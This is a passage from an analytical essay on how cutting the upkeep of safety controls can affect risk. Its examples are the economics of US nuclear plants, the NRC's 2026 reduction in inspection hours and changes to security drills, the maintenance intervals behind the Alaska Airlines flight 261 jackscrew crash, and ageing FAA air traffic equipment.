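Repair costs can be enough to close a plant. EIA describes three plants, 17 to 31 years old, that owners retired in the years before 1995 because replacing or modifying major parts wasn't worth the money.

A plant's profitability still depends heavily on the price of electricity. At $25 per MWh, an average plant with several reactors would have lost about $4.50 on each MWh it produced in 2023, and an average single-reactor plant would have lost about $16.60. The current federal tax credit for existing plants is worth up to $15 per MWh and shrinks as the price rises above $25. The full credit would make the multi-reactor plant profitable, but the single-reactor plant would still lose $1.62 per MWh, before counting the expenses that NEI excludes.

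Recent restart plans are further evidence that revenue matters. *Update on the Industry* (Neill, 2026) lists three closed plants that their owners plan to reopen: Palisades in Michigan, Duane Arnold in Iowa, and Crane in Pennsylvania, formerly Three Mile Island Unit 1. Each would still have only one operating reactor to cover its fixed costs, but demand for their electricity and the public support available have changed. Microsoft has agreed to buy Crane's power for 20 years, and the federal government is lending $1bn towards the restart. Ginna, a small plant in New York that was the eighth most expensive in EIA's ranking, is still running, and its owner has applied for permission to operate it for up to 80 years.

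Some plants sell electricity at market prices, so their owners bear the loss when costs exceed the price. Others belong to regulated utilities that can recover approved costs from their customers. In 2023, the market plants cost $28.11 per MWh and the regulated plants $34.56. Operating costs were almost equal, and nearly all of the difference was in capital spending, which was $3.72 at market plants and $9.63 at regulated ones. Market owners may have spent more carefully, or may have postponed replacements because they could not be sure of recovering the cost. The most expensive market plants had also closed by then, which lowered the group's average.

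The evidence suggests that high upkeep costs largely determined which plants were at risk, and low electricity prices determined when many of them closed. State support kept other at-risk plants open. Power Magazine cites an NEI count of 15 reactors saved by state action by 2020. None of these figures show how many plants would have survived with less safety spending.

### Why costs fell after 2012

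NEI gives much of the credit to Delivering the Nuclear Promise, an industry programme for sharing ways to work more cheaply. The programme aimed to cut total generating costs by 30%, and Power Magazine reports that they had fallen by nearly 32% by 2019. But the comparison starts from 2012, when costs peaked, and includes savings that have little to do with working methods. Costs fell by $21.07 between 2012 and 2023. Fuel accounts for $4.12 of that, largely because uranium had become cheaper, while capital accounts for $7.39 and operating costs for $9.55.

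Capital costs fell mostly because projects were completed. Yearly capital spending fell from $11.08bn in 2012 to $5.44bn in 2023. Spending on uprates, which are projects that increase a reactor's power, fell from $3.18bn to $90m, more than half of the total decrease. Regulatory projects account for at most 39% of the decrease, because spending on them was no higher in 2012 than at its 2014 peak.

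Operating costs fell later than capital costs. By 2016, capital costs had completed more than four-fifths of their total drop, while operating costs had completed little more than a third of theirs. An earlier edition of the NEI series, reported in Kallanish Energy's *Cost of U.S. nuclear generation at 8-year low*, shows the same order, with capital costs falling by 40.8% between 2012 and 2017 and operating costs by only 8.7%. The newer edition shows operating costs down about 12% by 2016, so NEI appears to have revised its data.

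Staff cuts probably account for much of the later saving. Labour made up more than half of operating costs in 2023, and its share had hardly changed since 2014. Operating costs per MWh fell by 26% between 2015 and 2023, so labour costs per MWh must have fallen by about a quarter too. Pay probably did not fall that much after inflation, and output barely changed, so plants must have used fewer hours of labour.

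Closing expensive plants also lowered the average cost without saving money at the plants that stayed open. The thirteen closed reactors had produced 85.1 million MWh a year, about a tenth of the industry's output. If they cost $12 more per MWh than the others, closing them would lower the average by about $1.20. Even if the gap were twice as large, the closures would account for only a small part of the $21 drop.

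It is harder to tell whether the remaining staff worked more efficiently or did less safety work. Capacity factors have stayed around 90% since 2002, and Neill gives 92.7% for 2025. If plants had widely neglected their turbines and main pumps, breakdowns would probably have reduced output by now. This supports the industry's claim that it found better methods, at least for the equipment that generates electricity.

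Electricity output is a much weaker measure of how well a plant maintains equipment used only in emergencies. A plant could test its backup generators half as often and produce just as much electricity. Skipping tests could even raise output slightly if some of them require the reactor to reduce power.

At least some of the savings were temporary. NEI reports that plants postponed maintenance and upgrades during the pandemic, and that catching up was the main reason capital costs rose from $6.11 per MWh in 2021 to $7.13 in 2022. Inspection findings and incident records would show better than cost figures whether plants also cut safety work.

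## Cutting federal inspection of nuclear plants

Much of the evidence on whether nuclear plants keep up their safety work comes from federal inspectors. In 2026, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) decided to cut those inspectors' hours by more than a third. Inspection is itself a safety control, and nearly all of its upkeep cost is labour. The NRC justifies the cut mainly by arguing that plants have fewer incidents than they did 25 years ago.

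### What the NRC cut

A baseline inspection is the standard set of checks that every operating plant receives, however well it performs. Plants with problems get extra inspections. At least two resident inspectors work at each site, and specialists visit from regional offices. They check samples of the plant's work, for example by confirming that the valves on an emergency pump are in the right position. Inspectors grade their findings by colour. Green means very low safety significance, white means low, and yellow and red are more serious.

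The baseline inspection programme required about 2,165 hours of direct inspection per site each year when it began in 2000, according to the staff paper that proposed the cut, *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (King, 2026). Before the cut, it required 2,012 hours at a typical two-reactor site, about what one full-time employee works in a year. The paper's breakdown by area adds up to slightly more than 2,012 hours. The percentages here are calculated from the hours.

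| Inspection area | Hours per year before | Staff proposal | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor safety | 1,145 | 797 | −30% |
| Emergency preparedness | 144 | 63 | −56% |
| Radiation protection | 115 | 71 | −38% |
| Security | 287 | 149 | −48% |
| Fault correction, event follow-up and performance data | 327 | 165 | −50% |
| Total | 2,018 | 1,245 | −38% |

The Commission approved the plan with changes on 25 March 2026 (Herrera 2026, *Staff Requirements*). The staff had wanted to abolish the team that visits every two years to check whether a plant finds and fixes its own faults. The Commission kept the team but made it smaller, narrowed its task and reduced its visits to one every three years. It also cut engineering inspections, which look for hidden weaknesses in the design and upkeep of safety equipment, more than the staff had proposed. The staff had proposed 175 hours every year, and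 the Commission chose 175 hours every three years.

According to Obadina and Siwy's *Problem Identification and Resolution (PI&R) and Engineering Inspection Procedure Changes*, these changes remove about 117 hours a year and restore 35. The final security figure may be as high as 170 hours. These numbers imply a total of roughly 1,160 to 1,180 hours, a cut of 41% or 42%. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* gives the reduction as 38%.

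Engineering inspection fell the most, from 280 hours a year to about 58. Two of the five commissioners had argued for keeping an annual visit. One of them, Crowell, wanted no further reduction until the NRC had thoroughly reviewed the new arrangement (*Commissioner Crowell's Comments on SECY-26-0014*). The previous arrangement had started only in 2023, and the Commission suspended its review, due after the start of 2027. The staff had already concluded that the previous arrangement met its safety aims but took too much of everyone's time.

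### The evidence for cutting

The staff compared incident records from the programme's early years with recent ones.

| Measure | Periods compared | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Accident precursors | 2000 to 2024 | About −60% |
| Reactor trips per year | First five years and since 2020 | About −50% |
| Findings worse than green, per year | 2000–2014 and since 2015 | About −70% |
| Performance indicators worse than green, per year | 2000–2014 and 2015–2024 | −86% |

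An accident precursor is an event or equipment fault that could have led to reactor damage if other things had also gone wrong. A trip is a sudden shutdown of the reactor. Thirteen reactors closed over the period and four started or restarted, but King reports essentially the same trends per reactor.

The fall in trips is the most reliable of these results because a reactor trip is an unambiguous event, though trips rose slightly towards 2024. The fall in serious findings is harder to interpret because part of it came from the NRC changing its thresholds for security findings. Much of the rest was a real improvement, since plant modifications made any given equipment failure less dangerous.

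King also argues that inspection hours had fallen by only 7% since 2000, so performance had improved much faster than inspection had shrunk. Crowell calls this comparison somewhat misleading, because hours rose to nearly 2,400 between 2007 and 2012 before coming down again. The full history fits either view. Serious findings became rarer after several years of unusually heavy inspection, which could mean that inspection improves plants with a delay. But they stayed rare after the NRC reduced the hours, so the last few hundred hours may have added little.

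### Two explanations for few incidents

A fall in incidents at nuclear plants may mean that the plants no longer need as much inspection, or that the inspection works. It is impossible to tell which from the incident record alone. King concedes that it is "not possible to produce an exact correlation" between these trends and the inspection hours needed, but concludes that better performance justifies fewer hours.

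The staff's best answer to this problem is that plants improved for reasons that include plant modifications, fewer places where a single failure can cause a shutdown, better maintenance programmes and additional emergency equipment. This argument is stronger for a redesigned cooling system, which remains in place without inspections, than for maintenance programmes and emergency pumps, which depend on continuing work. The NRC is also retiring its separate inspection procedure for maintenance effectiveness and moving selected parts of it into two other procedures.

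A simple example shows how hard it will be to tell who is right. Suppose the industry used to have 20 accident precursors a year and now has 8. If better plants explain the whole drop, cutting inspection won't change the number. If the number would return to 20 without inspectors, they are preventing 12 a year. Assuming prevention is proportional to inspection hours, a 38% cut in those hours would then add 4 or 5 a year, bringing the total to 12 or 13.

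Chance would typically move a yearly count of 8 up or down by about 3. One year with 12 precursors could therefore be bad luck, but two or three such years in a row would be hard to attribute to chance. If inspectors prevent only 2 precursors a year, the cut would add less than one a year, and the NRC would need about 55 years of data to distinguish that increase from chance at the usual statistical standard. Even that estimate assumes the harm appears immediately, whereas neglected equipment usually deteriorates slowly.

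The NRC's *Risk-Informed Baseline Inspection Program* (2026), the manual for the new inspections, took effect at every site on 1 July 2026. The NRC could have learned more by cutting inspection hours at half the sites, chosen at random, and comparing those sites with the other half after several years.

Records of who found each fault would also help, because inspectors add little if plants find nearly every serious fault first. One NRC employee quoted in *Trump has undermined the agency tasked with making sure America never has* (Nilsen, 2026) said inspectors had "found stuff the plants did not find", some of it significant. *Commissioner Marzano's Vote on SECY-26-0014* (Marzano, 2026) reports that recent inspections uncovered inadequate preventive maintenance, poor testing and weak programmes for managing old equipment. Neither source gives a count, so it is unclear how often inspectors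 find faults that plants have missed.

### Why counting findings can mislead

The staff also looked at how many findings each inspection procedure produced per hour, focusing on those that produced few. This is a sensible way to find wasted effort, but a procedure may also produce few findings because the plant expects the inspection and keeps the area in good order. Marzano adds that engineering inspectors look for equipment close to failing, so most of their findings are bound to be minor. In his view, the value of these inspections becomes clear only in an emergency, when the equipment has to work.

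An inspection team visits nuclear plants to check how they correct their faults. Over ten years, inspections of fault correction produced 972 findings, more than any other procedure. Twelve were serious enough to be rated white, and none of those came from the team's visits. King took this as a reason to abolish the team. Crowell replied that the team checks whether a plant's own system for catching problems works, and that a plant with a working system should fix most problems before they become that serious.

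The number of findings also depends on how much the NRC inspects. Green findings fell to their lowest point in 2020, when the pandemic disrupted inspections, and rose again as inspections recovered. The number of faults discovered because they affected the plant changed much less. Fewer findings after July 2026 would therefore be weak evidence that plants had become safer.

The NRC has made later comparisons harder still by changing what it records. A fault now generally counts as a green finding only if it had an actual effect, such as disabling a safety system. A fault that reduces the safety margin but leaves the equipment usable counts as minor, although the plant must still correct it. In January 2026 the Commission also decided that white findings identified by the plant itself would no longer count towards the plant's overall assessment (Safford, 2026, *Staff Requirements*).

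The last year before the cut is also a poor year for comparison. Aird (2026), in *Summary of Reactor Oversight Process Self-Assessment Activites in Calendar Year 2025*, reports that a government shutdown kept the NRC from meeting its own target for completing baseline inspections. Reactor trips and accident precursors should be more reliable measures than inspection findings, because they depend less on what inspectors look for.

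### Davis-Besse

In 2002, the NRC learned that extensive damage had developed at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant it had considered well run. Crowell cites the case as evidence that individual plants can have serious problems even in a mature industry.

The cooling water in reactors like Davis-Besse contains boric acid, which helps control the nuclear reaction but can corrode ordinary steel if it leaks. In 2001, other plants found cracks in the nozzles that pass through the reactor head, the steel lid of the vessel that holds the fuel. The NRC wanted the most vulnerable plants to inspect their nozzles by the end of the year. That would have forced Davis-Besse to shut down early, so its owner, FirstEnergy, asked to wait until a refuelling shutdown planned for the end of March 2002. NRC staff drafted an order to shut the plant down but accepted a compromise date of 16 February.

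In March, workers repairing the nozzles found that leaking acid had eaten through more than six inches of steel. Only a stainless-steel lining less than half an inch thick still held back the cooling water, which was at about 150 times atmospheric pressure. The lining held, and nobody was hurt. The plant stayed shut for two years, and repairs and replacement electricity cost about $600m.

The hole had been growing for years, so the postponement of nearly seven weeks did not cause it. Workers could have found it much earlier if they had cleaned all the acid deposits off the reactor head during previous shutdowns and examined the metal underneath. GAO concluded in 2004 that the NRC had inspected the plant less and asked fewer questions because it regarded FirstEnergy as a good performer.

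The 2026 staff paper recommends fewer hours for reviewing boric acid corrosion, citing a survey and the industry's performance, and leaves the rest of that inspection largely unchanged. The same failure won't necessarily follow, because plants must still look for leaks themselves, and many have since installed new reactor heads with nozzles that resist cracking. But the NRC is again using good performance as a reason to inspect less closely.

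If an inspector's hour costs $300, cutting 773 hours at each of about 54 sites would save roughly $12.5m a year, not counting the time that plant staff spend on inspections. At that rate, it would take 48 years to save the $600m that the Davis-Besse outage cost. On money alone, the hours would be worth keeping if they prevented one such outage in that time, but nobody knows whether they would.

### Critics and the NRC's reply

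Stephen Burns, a former NRC commissioner, doesn't object in principle to a reduction, but he told Nilsen that the agency has to be careful and evaluate whether it has done the right thing. The NRC employee who spoke to Nilsen expected inspectors to miss more problems, but did not expect the cut to cause another major accident, because the industry takes safety seriously.

Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, argues more broadly that President Trump's executive orders have essentially destroyed the NRC's independence. One of those orders directed the NRC to revise its oversight to reduce unnecessary burdens, and a bipartisan 2024 law had already required it to look for improvements. The staff were therefore working towards a reduction from the start, which is a reason to examine their evidence closely but doesn't make it wrong.

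NRC chairman Ho Nieh said the changes "right-size our oversight program", according to Nuclear News' *NRC adopts ROP updates* (2026). Jeremy Groom, a senior NRC official, argued that inspections of security, radiation protection and emergency planning yield few findings because plants now manage those areas well. Scott Burnell, an NRC spokesman, said inspections had averaged more than 1,900 hours a year since 2018 while performance kept improving. But performance would also be expected to improve under steady inspection if the inspections were working.

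Burnell's stronger point is that the NRC can restore the hours if safety declines. The Commission's order allows this after "a significant decline in safety performance", but doesn't define such a decline. Crowell had asked the staff to explain by the end of 2026 which results would count as a sign of harm, but the order includes no such deadline. The NRC aims to finish its main assessment by December 2028, two and a half years after the cut took effect. It could detect only a large effect by then, based on the figures in the earlier example.

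Restoring the hours would also require people who know how to inspect a reactor. Crowell told senators that the NRC had lost 510 employees in 16 months and hired 59, according to FedScoop's *NRC efficiency plan to reuse DOE, DOD data met with skepticism*. The Commission wants regional inspectors to learn licensing work as it focuses more on approving new reactors, but Crowell doubts that short training courses can make these specialists interchangeable. If he is right, the NRC would have to spend some of the savings on keeping spare inspectors to make its promise credible.

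### Mock attacks

The Commission approved the security changes separately in early April 2026. *Recommendations for Revising the Security Baseline Inspection Program Including the Force-on-Force Inspection* (King, 2026) had proposed replacing eight of the 11 security inspection procedures with two new ones, which would cut direct inspection hours by about half.

The most disputed change concerns mock attacks, in which a team playing intruders tries to reach vital equipment and the plant's guards try to stop them. Federal law requires these exercises at least every three years and requires the NRC to limit conflicts of interest that could affect the results. The NRC has run the exercises until now. Under the order in Safford's April *Staff Requirements* (2026), plants will run them and the NRC will watch once the current three-year cycle ends in 2028.

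In the Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Counter-Terrorism Inspections Weakened as NRC Loses Independence* (2026), Lyman argues that letting plants run their own tests creates an unacceptable conflict of interest, and he compares the new exercises to professional wrestling. In Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026), Groom replies that the NRC will still choose the target, and that plants can make the mock attacks more realistic because they know their own buildings.

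The NRC will also stop labelling exercises "effective" or "ineffective". Groom expects both sides to learn more if they worry less about winning. That may be true, but the labels gave the NRC a simple record of how often guards failed. Such a record matters more for security than for reactor trips, because real attacks are so rare that a plant could have weak defences for decades without anyone noticing. If the NRC drops the labels and hands over the exercises, it will need another way to tell whether guards are getting better or worse.

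### Testing the alarms on radioactive materials

The NRC has also proposed dropping a testing requirement outside power plants. Current rules require a formal programme for maintaining and testing the intrusion alarms and related equipment that protect larger quantities of radioactive material, such as the sources that some hospitals use to treat cancer. *Modernizing Requirements Relating to Physical Protection of Category 1 and Category 2* (2026), a proposed rule published in the Federal Register in April, would remove that requirement.

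The NRC estimates that the proposed change to alarm testing would save about $1.69m over ten years before discounting, according to PolicyRisk's *NRC Beefs Up Rules to Shield Radioactive Materials Better* (2026). Spread over about 960 licence holders, that is $176 each per year. The proposal would save far more by requiring security refresher training every three years instead of every year ($70.9m) and by ending weekly checks that Category 2 material is still there ($32.1m). Alarm testing accounts for about 1.5% of the savings that PolicyRisk lists.

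Licence holders would still have to detect and respond to attempts to remove the material, so many might keep testing their alarms. In that case the rule would save less than the NRC estimates. If they stopped testing, an alarm could fail without anyone knowing. Under the current weekly check, staff should still notice within a week that Category 2 material is missing. The proposal would remove both the testing requirement and the weekly check, so if an alarm failed, a theft could go undiscovered for much longer.

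## Longer maintenance intervals on airliners

Another way to lower the upkeep cost of a safety control is to do the same work less often. The NRC spaced out its engineering inspections in 2026, and the effect may not be clear for years. Airlines have been lengthening maintenance intervals since the 1960s, and their experience includes a large success and a fatal mistake.

### How an airline sets an interval

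For each new type of airliner, a committee of manufacturers and airlines, chaired by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), draws up a minimum list of maintenance tasks and intervals. The manufacturer turns this list into a planning document and instructions for mechanics. Each airline then writes its own programme and submits it to the FAA for approval.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, describes Alaska Airlines' maintenance programme in *Loss of Control and Impact with Pacific Ocean Alaska Airlines Flight 261* (2003). Mechanics did many of the tasks in packages. The A check came at least every 250 flight hours. The C check came every 15 months and could keep an aircraft in the hangar for most of a week. Packages save labour because mechanics open up each part of the aircraft once for several jobs. But lengthening the time between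 C checks also lengthens the interval for every task in the package.

A board of Alaska's maintenance managers decided on such changes, using records of breakdowns, pilots' reports and the condition of parts sent for repair. If it had data to justify the change, it could lengthen a package's interval by up to 10% without the FAA's approval, which it needed for anything more. The 10% applied to the current interval, so eight such increases in a row would more than double it.

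### Overhauls that did not improve reliability

Airlines used to remove many parts at a fixed age, take them apart and rebuild them, because they assumed that older parts fail more often. In *Reliability-Centered Maintenance* (1978), a study sponsored by the US Defense Department, Nowlan and Heap of United Airlines explain why airlines gave up much of this work. Failure records had shown that many parts were no more likely to fail when old than when new, so overhauling them more often did not help. The FAA had found the same with certain engines, whose failure rate stayed high regardless of the overhaul schedule.

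According to AviationPros' *MSG-3, The Intelligent Maintenance*, about 89% of items gain no reliability from an age limit. Overhauls could even reduce reliability, because some parts fail soon after installation. Suppose 2% of pumps fail in their first 100 flight hours and 0.5% in every 100 hours after that. If an airline overhauls the pumps every 1,000 hours, it can expect about 6.5 failures per 100 pumps in each 1,000 hours. If it overhauls them every 5,000 hours, it can expect an average of about 5.3 over the same number of hours.

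The savings were large. The first maintenance programme for the Douglas DC-8 scheduled overhauls for 339 items, while the programme for the later DC-10 scheduled only seven. United spent more than 4 million staff hours on major structural inspections of its DC-8s before reaching an inspection interval of 20,000 flight hours. It reached the same interval on the larger and more complex Boeing 747 after 66,000 staff hours, about a sixtieth as many.

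Nowlan and Heap report that reliability did not decline. But they were describing their own employer's success, and the 747 was a newer design. The figures cover only the work needed to reach a long interval, so they don't show that yearly maintenance became 60 times cheaper. Still, design differences alone are unlikely to explain such a large gap.

### Deciding whether a task is worth doing

The method is called reliability-centred maintenance. Analysts first pick out the parts whose failure would endanger people or cost a lot of money, along with any whose failure the crew would not notice. They then work out what would happen if each part failed, which determines what a maintenance task has to achieve.

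| Result of a failure | What the task must do | If no task can do it |
|---|---|---|
| People are in danger | Reduce the risk to an acceptable level | Redesign the part |
| Nobody notices until something else fails | Keep the hidden function available | Redesign if safety is at stake |
| The aircraft is out of service | Cost less than the failures it prevents | Repair the part when it fails |
| The airline pays only for the repair | Cost less than the repairs it prevents | Repair the part when it fails |

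Next, analysts check whether a task suits the way the part fails. Inspecting a part for damage works only if the damage is detectable before the part fails. Overhauling or discarding a part at a certain age makes sense only if it becomes more likely to fail with age. If a part has a hidden function, as a backup system does, mechanics can test whether it has already failed, as engineers do in chemical plants.

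When safety is not at stake, the decision depends on cost. Suppose a pump fails once every 10,000 flight hours, and each failure costs $20,000 more than a planned repair, or $2 per flight hour. A $500 inspection every 1,000 hours that catches half of these failures costs 50 cents per flight hour and saves $1. If a failure cost only $5,000 more than a planned repair, the inspection would save only 25 cents per flight hour, so it would not be worth doing.

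A new aircraft has no service record, so analysts start with cautious maintenance intervals. The airline then examines parts as they age and uses the results to lengthen or shorten each interval. Nowlan and Heap call this process "age exploration". Without it, the airline could only guess whether a long interval was safe.

### The jackscrew on flight 261

On 31 January 2000, Alaska Airlines flight 261 crashed into the Pacific off California on its way from Puerto Vallarta, Mexico, to San Francisco. All 88 people on board died, according to the NTSB. The aircraft was an MD-83, part of the McDonnell Douglas MD-80 series.

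An MD-80's horizontal stabiliser, the small wing across the tail, tilts to keep the aircraft level. A motor turns a steel screw, called a jackscrew, inside a softer metal nut to raise or lower the front of the stabiliser. On flight 261, the worn threads inside the nut sheared off and the screw jammed. When the motor freed it, the screw pulled up through the nut and the aircraft dived. The pilots stopped the dive, but about ten minutes later the last parts holding the stabiliser broke.

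The jackscrew had no backup. The older DC-8 had two jackscrews, but its successors had one. The nut had two separate sets of threads so one could carry the load if the other broke, but both wore down together.

Two controls protected the threads. Mechanics greased the screw and nut to slow the wear, and at longer intervals they did an end play check, which measures how far the screw can move inside the nut. A new jackscrew has less than 0.010 inches of end play. An airline must replace the assembly if it has more than 0.040 inches, which costs $80,000 according to AVM Magazine. That limit was cautious, because a nut worn to 0.040 inches could still bear ten times the highest load in the design, according to a Boeing manager's testimony.

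### How the two intervals grew

The table shows Alaska's intervals in flight hours. Where the airline set an interval in months, the NTSB estimated the hours from how much the aircraft were flying at the time.

| Date | Greasing | Wear check | Evidence for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 1985 | 700 | 5,000 | First approved programme |
| March 1987 | 500 | 5,000 | Greasing became more frequent |
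| July 1988 | 1,000 | 26 months (6,400) | NTSB found none |
| February 1991 | 1,200 | 26 months | NTSB found none |
| December 1994 | 1,600 | 26 months | NTSB found none |
| April 1996 | 1,600 | 30 months (9,550) | Records of five aircraft |
| July 1996 | 8 months (2,550) | 30 months (9,550) | Manufacturer's new interval |
| April 2000 | 650 | 2,000 | FAA orders after the crash |

Part of the growth in flight hours between maintenance tasks needed no approval. Alaska was the only US airline to set these two intervals in months with no limit on flight hours, and it was flying its aircraft more each year. At the 1996 rate, the old 26-month interval came to about 8,300 hours, compared with 6,400 in 1988. Heavier flying therefore added about 1,900 hours between wear checks, and the four extra months added about 1,300. The manufacturer also recommended a wear check every 30 months, but with a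 limit of 7,000 or 7,200 flight hours, depending on the edition of its guidance.

Less frequent greasing saved very little labour. Boeing estimated that each greasing took about 4.5 staff hours, including opening and closing the access panels. At the 1996 rate of flying, greasing every 2,550 hours instead of every 500 saved about 28 staff hours per aircraft each year. Across Alaska's 34 MD-80s, that was about 940 hours, or half of one employee's working year. If labour cost $85 an hour, the airline saved about $80,000 a year, the price of one jackscrew assembly. Fewer hangar visits may have been worth more than the labour saved.

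### The evidence for the 1996 extensions

In April 1996, Alaska lengthened the time between C checks from 13 to 15 months. The wear check was done at every second C check, so its interval grew too. To justify the change, the airline had reviewed the faults that mechanics recorded during C checks on five aircraft, from a fleet of a little over 40. It kept the old intervals for two other greasing tasks that had a history of problems, but it did not examine the wear check separately. The FAA approved the change about a month after Alaska submitted this evidence.

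Five aircraft were too few to rule out a rare fault. After the crash, investigators found that three of Alaska's 34 MD-80s, including the one that crashed, had nuts that wore much too fast. A random sample of five from that fleet would miss all three about 60% of the time. The records were also a poor guide to wear, because mechanics did not have to write down a measurement that was within the 0.040-inch limit. A nut with a clean record could be barely worn or about to reach the limit.

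To support the July extension of the greasing interval to 2,550 flight hours, Alaska cited the manufacturer's latest guidance, which allowed 3,600. The industry committee that set this figure had lengthened the interval for the whole C check without analysing each task in it. It had not considered the manufacturer's earlier recommendation of 600 to 900 hours, and Boeing's design engineers did not know about the change. The FAA official who chaired the committee testified that reliability data from airlines and the manufacturer supported the longer interval.

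There was evidence against longer intervals for the jackscrew. In 1984, McDonnell Douglas told airlines that three jackscrew assemblies had worn out in less than 6,000 flight hours, and it blamed poor greasing. In 1990, another airline found a nut worn past the limit after 5,780 hours. The manufacturer surveyed airlines and, in a 1991 letter that Alaska's maintenance department received, repeated its advice to grease the jackscrew every 600 hours.

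The main purpose of checking the nuts every 9,550 flight hours was to find the few that wore much faster than average. In the survey, wear on the MD-80 averaged 0.0013 inches per 1,000 flight hours. At that rate, a new nut would take about 25,000 hours to reach the limit, so the check would seem frequent for an average nut.

### How two extensions removed the margin

Evidence from the rest of Alaska Airlines' fleet suggests that a proper greasing lasted at least 2,550 flight hours. When the airline greased its jackscrews every 500 hours, mechanics could have missed four greasings in a row without leaving the threads dry. Once the interval was 2,550 hours, no evidence showed that the grease would last if they missed even one.

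The wear check was meant to catch excess wear from a missed greasing. In September 1997, mechanics measured the gap on the accident aircraft at 0.040 inches, then at 0.033 on a repeat check. The aircraft flew nearly 9,000 more hours before it crashed. The NTSB calculated that threads start to give way at about 0.093 inches of wear. If the gap widened steadily from 0.033 inches to that point over those hours, the rate was about 0.0067 inches per 1,000 hours, five times the average in the survey. The next table shows what mechanics would have measured at the following check.

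| Wear rate | Check after 5,000 hours | Check after 9,550 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Average (0.0013 inches per 1,000 hours) | 0.040 inches | 0.045 inches |
| Accident aircraft (0.0067 inches per 1,000 hours) | 0.066 inches | 0.097 inches, too late |

Poor greasing and the longer check interval led to disaster only in combination. The longer interval would have done no harm with good greasing, and a check after 5,000 hours would probably have found the worn nut in time even with poor greasing. The calculation is rough, because nobody knows how the wear rate changed over those 28 months.

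The check interval also determines how many chances mechanics have to find a problem. For well-understood damage, standard practice is to allow two inspections before the part is likely to fail. On the accident aircraft, the manufacturer's original interval of 3,600 hours would have provided two checks between September 1997 and the accident, and Alaska's 1985 interval would have provided one. The 1996 interval provided none, because the next check was not due until March 2000.

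The FAA accepted the two extensions separately, three months apart. Neither the five aircraft records nor the manufacturer's guidance covered the effect of making both changes.

### Long intervals or poor work?

A long lubrication interval alone did not wear out jackscrews. After the crash, the FAA ordered inspections of similar aircraft across the country. The Seattle Times' *Many airlines lubricated jackscrews more often than Alaska* (2000) reported problems on six of Alaska's 34 aircraft. US Airways, which greased its jackscrews about as rarely, had none on 62 aircraft. If problems had been equally likely at both airlines, the chance of all six being at Alaska would have been about 1 in 700. The two fleets may have differed in age and use, but the quality of the work is a more likely explanation.

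The maintenance records showed that the accident aircraft had received every scheduled greasing, most recently four months before the crash, but investigators found no working grease on the threads. The FAA's *McDonnell Douglas MD-83* adds that dried residue had plugged the passage that should have carried grease to them. The mechanic responsible for the last greasing said the job took about an hour. When investigators asked how he could tell whether he had done it properly, he answered, "I don't." Nobody had to inspect his work, and a hand inside the small access panel blocked the view of the jackscrew.

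The 1997 wear check also nearly caught the problem. The first shift measured the gap at exactly 0.040 inches and planned to replace the nut. Alaska had no spare in stock, and the work card cited instructions for a different aircraft model. Three days later another shift repeated the check, got 0.033 inches five times and cleared the aircraft. Both readings were within the limit, so Alaska could keep using the nut.

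The NTSB concluded that poor greasing caused the accident and that both extended intervals, the FAA's approval of them, and the lack of a backup for the threads contributed. Boeing, which had merged with McDonnell Douglas, blamed poor greasing and the longer wear-check interval in its *Alaska Airlines Flight 261 Submission*. The NTSB's account is more complete, because the manufacturer's own guidance had made infrequent greasing look acceptable.

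The FAA might have found the poor work earlier, but its inspectors had been spending less time at Alaska Airlines since the agency changed its oversight system in 1998. In November 1999, a local FAA supervisor warned in a memo that staff shortages were increasing the risk of an accident at the airline.

### When a longer interval is justified

United and Alaska both reduced maintenance because of good service records, but United's method required much more evidence, including data on the part in question. Alaska could have collected such data by recording the gap at every check and calculating how fast each nut was wearing, as the NTSB later recommended for all operators.

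An airline also needs to know how the part fails. If a part is no more likely to fail as it ages, scheduled overhauls achieve nothing and the airline can drop them. But a jackscrew nut wears gradually, and in laboratory tests similar metal wore about ten times faster without grease. The argument for dropping routine overhauls therefore did not justify greasing a jackscrew less often.

Finally, something must still prevent an accident if the reduced maintenance proves inadequate. On most aircraft systems, a backup does this. The jackscrew had no backup, so the wear check was the only protection against poor greasing, and Alaska should have kept doing that check frequently while trying out a longer greasing interval. The NTSB recommended that airlines justify each change to a critical task separately and allow for someone missing the task or doing it badly.

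Airlines can also replace some fixed intervals with monitoring, a term that covers two different practices. In an older FAA circular, "condition-monitoring" meant analysing how parts performed without setting limits or requiring any action, which suits parts that can fail without danger. For a jackscrew, mechanics have to measure the wear accurately so they can replace the part before it fails.

The NTSB found that wear readings could be wrong by as much as 0.030 inches in either direction. By the rough estimate above, the accident aircraft's gap would have been 0.066 inches after 5,000 hours, and an error that large could have produced a reading of 0.036 inches, which was within the limit. Normal wear over 2,000 hours is less than 0.003 inches, a tenth of the possible error, so two readings can't reliably show how fast a nut is wearing.

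For this reason, the NTSB doubted that even the FAA's new check every 2,000 hours was frequent enough. On one Hawaiian Airlines aircraft, grit in the grease had worn a nut at 0.015 inches per 1,000 hours. A nut that started just within the limit and wore at that rate would be worn by about 0.07 inches at the next check and 0.10 at the one after, so one missed or inaccurate check could cause another crash. The FAA replied that a nut could carry normal loads even when worn past 0.080 inches, and that mechanics could notice metal debris each time they greased the jackscrew.

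## Ageing air traffic control equipment

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) runs US air traffic control as well as regulating airlines. It often can't buy parts for its air traffic control equipment because nobody makes them any more, whereas an airline can usually buy a new jackscrew when an old one wears out.

Radars and beacons locate aircraft, and radios let controllers talk to pilots. Automation systems combine aircraft positions with flight plans on the controllers' screens, and landing aids guide pilots to the runway. A telecommunications network connects all this equipment. Technicians test and adjust it, repair faults, keep spare parts and install software updates. GAO's *Air Traffic Control* (2024) gives examples of how hard this upkeep has become.

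| Equipment | What it does | Upkeep problem |
|---|---|---|
| Beacons for high-altitude traffic | Locate aircraft that carry transponders | Average age of 20 years; replacement antennas no longer available |
| Airport surface radar | Tracks aircraft and vehicles on runways and warns of conflicts | Very few spares for many components; some need special engineering |
| Instrument landing systems | Guide aircraft on final approach | Most of about 1,257 are over 25 years old; no manufacturer support for the commonest type |

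Workers sometimes 3D-print parts for obsolete machines, according to Texas Public Radio's *FAA head details causes behind November national ground stop* (2026). Other parts come from online auction sites, as *US flight shutdown exposes deepening air traffic network crisis* (2026) reports.

### GAO's 2024 review

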